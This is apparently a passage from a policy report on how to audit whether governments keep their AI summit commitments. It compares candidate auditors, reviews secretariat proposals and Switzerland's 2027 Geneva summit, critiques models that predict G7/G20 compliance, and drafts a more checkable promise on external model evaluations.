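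If a researcher costs 1,000 Swiss francs a day and finishes one score a day, the audit would cost about 750,000 francs, or 1.5 million with a second researcher scoring everything separately. For comparison, the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A smaller audit of ten promises and 16 governments would need at most 160 scores, the same number as for the Kananaskis summit.

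### The candidates

Six kinds of organisation could plausibly do the work. The ratings below are judgements, based mainly on how similar bodies have behaved.

| Who | Independence | Access to evidence | Cost | Acceptance by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | High | Public sources only | Low with volunteers | Needs no permission |
| Non-profit | Depends on its funders | Public sources and voluntary submissions | Moderate | Needs no permission |
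| OECD | Limited, since member governments run it | Good for its members | Moderate, since it has staff | Weak outside its membership |
| UN body | Limited, since governments oversee it | Whatever governments submit | High | Broad, but slow to agree |
| Summit host | Low, since it would grade itself and its guests | Good for its own summit | Low | Easy to agree, but lasts a year |
| Standing secretariat | Depends on who pays and appoints staff | Good, if governments agree to report | High | Needs negotiation |

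A university group could start immediately, but it might struggle to continue. The Global Governance Program decides how many commitments to score partly by how many assessors are available, so an audit run this way would cover fewer commitments in a year with few volunteers. A non-profit can hire staff, and in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), Partnership on AI offered to track summit commitments. However, its partners include AI companies, so it would be checking some of its own partners.

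The OECD already runs a voluntary system in which AI developers report how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD now hosts, lists plans to widen the system's scope and bring in more participants (GPAI 2026). Running the system has given the OECD experience with forms and follow-up questions, although the forms contain companies' own accounts of what they did. The OECD's larger weakness as an auditor is that neither China nor India is a member.

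An audit at the United Nations would include every member state. All 193 met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But the American government has rejected global governance of AI, and a process that needs every government's consent may end up naming none of them, as happened with the climate stocktake. The UN has one precedent for naming countries, the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each member's human rights record in turn.

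No candidate does well on everything, so dividing the work would make sense. A small secretariat could keep the official list of promises and collect governments' reports, and a university group could score compliance. Governments would probably accept a secretariat more readily if it didn't grade them. The university group could use the secretariat's records, and could still search public sources if a government refused to report.

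### What researchers propose and what Switzerland has done

Velasco and colleagues compared three kinds of secretariat in a January 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University. In the lightest version, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts. This is cheap and flexible, but records can get lost when the host changes. In the heaviest version, a permanent body has its own staff and funding and tracks commitments from summit to summit. Governments would have to negotiate its powers and pay for it, and some might distrust the organisation that housed it. The memo's example is the OECD, which does not include China.

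The memo recommends a compromise in which a small core team stays for several summits while each host keeps control of much of the agenda. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between summits, partly to review progress on earlier promises. The memo proposes a core group for advanced AI and lists 15 countries and the European Union as possible members. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China, so an auditor would have a fixed group containing all three. Leading AI companies would also take part, at least as observers, which would be awkward if the group reviewed the companies' own promises.

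In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues repeated the call for a more durable secretariat.

Writing for the research organisation GovAI before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues wanted the summit series to become the main global forum for tracking companies' safety commitments. Companies would update participants on their safety frameworks at each summit, and the network of safety institutes would report its findings more regularly. Dennis and colleagues thought securing existing promises might matter more than making stronger ones.

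The Swiss hosts have heard similar requests. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (April 2026) summarised a roundtable with 42 participants and 52 substantive written submissions. One of its 15 recommendations was to set up a follow-up mechanism before the summit, including a way to track the results. Two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate the roundtable, so the idea reached the government directly. The contributors were mostly people already interested in the summit, and the organisers do not present the contributions as a representative survey.

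A month later, Switzerland's communications office co-hosted an online workshop with civil society groups. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), participants asked for independent monitoring, reviews between summits, and a public register that would give each commitment an owner and a timeline. The office said it was considering how to make the summit series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work.

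So far the hosts have shown more interest in continuity than in checking whether promises are kept. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published in August, describes the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and a series of preparatory events. It introduces Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit. It does not mention a secretariat or a procedure for tracking commitments.

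Members of every group in the Swiss parliament have submitted motions asking for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it, and the government recommends accepting them, according to *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026). Andrey, a Green member of parliament who supports the motions, wants international rules for extreme risks and independent testing of AI models. He warns against a summit that produces only a group photo, but in the column he doesn't propose checking whether governments kept the promises they made at earlier summits.

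India hosted the AI summit in 2026, Switzerland will host it in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). As a modest step before any secretariat exists, Switzerland could agree with the other two governments to maintain one public list of promises and pass it on to the next host.

### Could software do the scoring?

The Toronto researchers have used machine learning to predict compliance. In *AI for Global Governance*, Rapson and Kirton trained models on 5,994 past scores for G7 members and 7,940 for G20 members. The models predict whether a member will comply fully, using information such as a commitment's wording and subject, the member's past record, economic conditions and the dates of ministers' meetings. Anyone can enter a new commitment in an online tool and see which members are most likely to fail to comply.

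Rapson and Kirton tested the models on scores they had held back from training. A logistic regression, which combines the effects of features in a fairly simple formula, was right 67% of the time. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees, was right 88% of the time for the G7 and 86% for the G20.

A program that always predicted full compliance would be right about 62% of the time for the G7 and 54% for the G20, because members fully met those shares of their commitments. The regression is only five points better than that for the G7. The random forest does far better, but its test may have been too easy. Each commitment has a separate score for every member, and those scores tend to be similar. If the model trained on Canada's and Japan's scores for a commitment, Italy's score would have been much easier to predict.

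Rapson and Kirton do not explain how they chose the scores they held back. A better test would hold back whole summits, so that every commitment in the test was new to the model.

Even an accurate prediction can't replace a score, because it isn't based on what a government did after the summit. Rapson and Kirton list the 20 commitments from the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi that members seemed least likely to keep, and name the three members most at risk of failing to keep each one. Indonesia is named for all 20. The list might help an auditor decide where to look, but using it to fill in missing scores would lower Indonesia's score because of its past record, whatever it had done since the summit.

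A language model could search ministry websites in dozens of languages and draft an entry for a person to check. It could also flag suspicious figures, such as the 18.8 billion dollars for electricity in the Dominican Republic. Rapson and Kirton's accuracy figures don't show how well this would work, because they are for predicting scores, which is a different task from reading evidence.

An auditor could test a language model on the Kananaskis report by giving it the evidence and guidelines without the scores. A model that answered +1 every time would match 66% of the analysts' scores, so the auditor should measure agreement beyond chance and compare it with the agreement between two human scorers. The auditor should also have the model search for evidence itself, then check whether it finds the actions in the report and whether any other actions it lists are real.

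### Which wording goes with compliance?

The coding manual defines more than 20 compliance catalysts. Coders record each one as present or absent, however often it appears in a commitment. Five are especially relevant to AI promises:

| Catalyst | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "By the next summit" or "by 2030" | A promise with no date |
| Target | A number, or "full implementation" of a defined initiative | A date alone |
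| Named agency | Working through a particular body or initiative | General references to the private sector |
| Money | A set sum, or a promise to increase financial support | General references to investment |
| Promised review | "We will review progress on our action plan at our next summit" | Collecting data on the issue in general |

Rapson and Kirton's results for the G20 from 2008 to 2021 suggest that dates and money are linked to lower compliance, although one might expect all five features to help by making a promise clearer and harder to forget. The results include no effects for targets, named agencies or promised reviews.

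They describe their results as changes in the probability of compliance, but these are almost certainly changes in the odds (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying). One of the G7 effects is +166%, which would raise a 62% probability to well over 100%. The last column below therefore treats the effects as changes in the odds, and shows what each would mean for a commitment that otherwise had an average chance of full compliance.

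| Feature | Group | Reported effect | Chance of full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | G20 | +55% | 54% → 65% |
| Ministers met before the summit | G7 | +30% | 62% → 68% |
| More strongly binding verb | G20 | +37% | 54% → 62% |
| Timeframe of several years | G20 | −37% | 54% → 43% |
| Specific date | G20 | −40% | 54% → 41% |
| Money | G20 | −55% | 54% → 35% |

For example, the starting odds for a date are 54 ÷ 46, or about 1.17. Reducing them by 40% gives 0.70, a probability of 41%.

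This doesn't mean that deadlines make governments less reliable, because a deadline also gives analysts a stricter test. If two governments each start a research programme in December, the one that promised it by June has failed, while the one that promised it "in due course" may get full marks. Leaders may also set sums and dates mostly for large projects, which are harder to complete regardless of how the commitment is worded.

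The positive effects are just as hard to interpret. Rapson and Kirton think that ministers' meetings and stronger verbs are among the factors most likely to have a real influence, because meetings help governments coordinate and firm wording may create urgency. That is plausible, but ministers tend to meet about subjects their governments already care about. In the G7 data, the odds of compliance are 105% higher when a commitment mentions democracy or human rights, but adding those words to a promise about semiconductors probably wouldn't make governments more likely to keep it.

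The G7 and G20 results also conflict. Commitments on "international cooperation" had 138% higher odds of compliance in the G7 but 40% lower odds in the G20. Digital commitments, the category closest to AI, did better than average in both groups, by 130% in the G7 and 19% in the G20. By Rapson and Kirton's measure, all the features together explain only 7.3% of the variation in compliance in the G7 and 8.3% in the G20. Diplomats should include dates and sums of money, even if scores fall as a result, because these details make a promise possible to check.

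### Rewriting a vague promise

At Seoul, ministers only recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of AI models that could pose severe risks. The Geneva signatories could write this instead:

> By 31 March 2028, each of us will carry out or help pay for at least one external evaluation of a frontier AI model for severe risks, alone or with others. We will do this through a public body that we will name by 30 September 2027. Each of us will publish the model's name, the date of the evaluation and our contribution in money or staff. We will review the results at the 2028 summit.

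The new version has a target, two deadlines, a named agency and a promised review. It doesn't set an amount of money, but it would produce figures that governments could use to set one later. A country with no AI developers can comply by contributing to a joint test. The facts that governments have to publish wouldn't help anyone misuse a model, so secrecy would be a poor reason to omit them. An annex would still have to define which models count as frontier AI, perhaps by referring to a list that the network of AI institutes updates every six months.

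The scoring guideline is now short:

| Score | What the government did |
|---|---|
| +1 | Met both deadlines and published all three facts |
| 0 | Completed or helped to pay for an evaluation by the 2028 summit, but missed a deadline or left out a fact |
| −1 | Did neither by the 2028 summit |

The promise would be easy for the United Kingdom, whose institute already tests models, and harder for a government starting from nothing. Signatories could set higher targets for countries with more capacity. They would also need to set a minimum contribution, because otherwise 28 governments could each pay a token amount towards the same test and all earn +1.

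The White House has recently set companies similar deadlines. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

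An analyst could check the December steps by asking each company whether it has a safety team and who its auditor is. That makes 12 answers, and the only term likely to need much definition is "outside". By contrast, ministers at Seoul left analysts to decide what "promoting" evaluations would involve.

The White House announced the December deadline on 3 December, only four weeks ahead, so the companies may have agreed to steps they had nearly finished. A company could also hire an auditor and show it very little. But the announcement came two months after the signing, which suggests that when leaders at a summit can agree only on general wording, their officials can add names and dates afterwards.

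### Would scoring make governments promise less?

A government that knows it will be scored has a reason to promise only what is easy. The G20 results suggest it could do this by leaving dates and money out of its commitments. Governments might also stop signing. Dennis and colleagues warned that demanding too much too quickly could put participation at risk, and Velasco and colleagues worried that rigid rules would drive countries away.

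The G7's history offers little evidence that scoring has weakened its promises. The share of commitments that Kirton counts as ambitious fell from 93% in 1975 to 51% in 1996, but the G7 Research Group began its annual assessments with the 1996 summit, so the assessments can't have caused that decline. Coding every Kananaskis commitment, not just those selected for scoring, would help show whether the decline continued.

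Some governments have declined to join AI agreements even when there was no scorecard, as China did at Seoul and the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. The G7 governments have kept making commitments through three decades of outside scoring, but they may pay little attention to the scores. The AI summits have no fixed membership, so their hosts have more reason to worry that scoring would deter governments from joining.

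Publishing two texts could reduce the risk. Every participant could endorse a general declaration, and a smaller group could sign a short list of promises with names and dates. The leaders in Seoul did something like this when they attached the Statement of Intent to their Declaration, although the same governments agreed to both. With separate lists of signatories, a cautious government could stay at the summit without weakening the promises others wanted to make.

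Auditors can also make easy promises less rewarding by reporting how many checkable promises a government has kept, as well as its average score. Suppose one government makes ten dated promises and keeps six, while another makes two vague ones and keeps both. If a broken promise earned −1, their averages would be 60% and 100%, but the first government would have kept six checkable promises and the second none.
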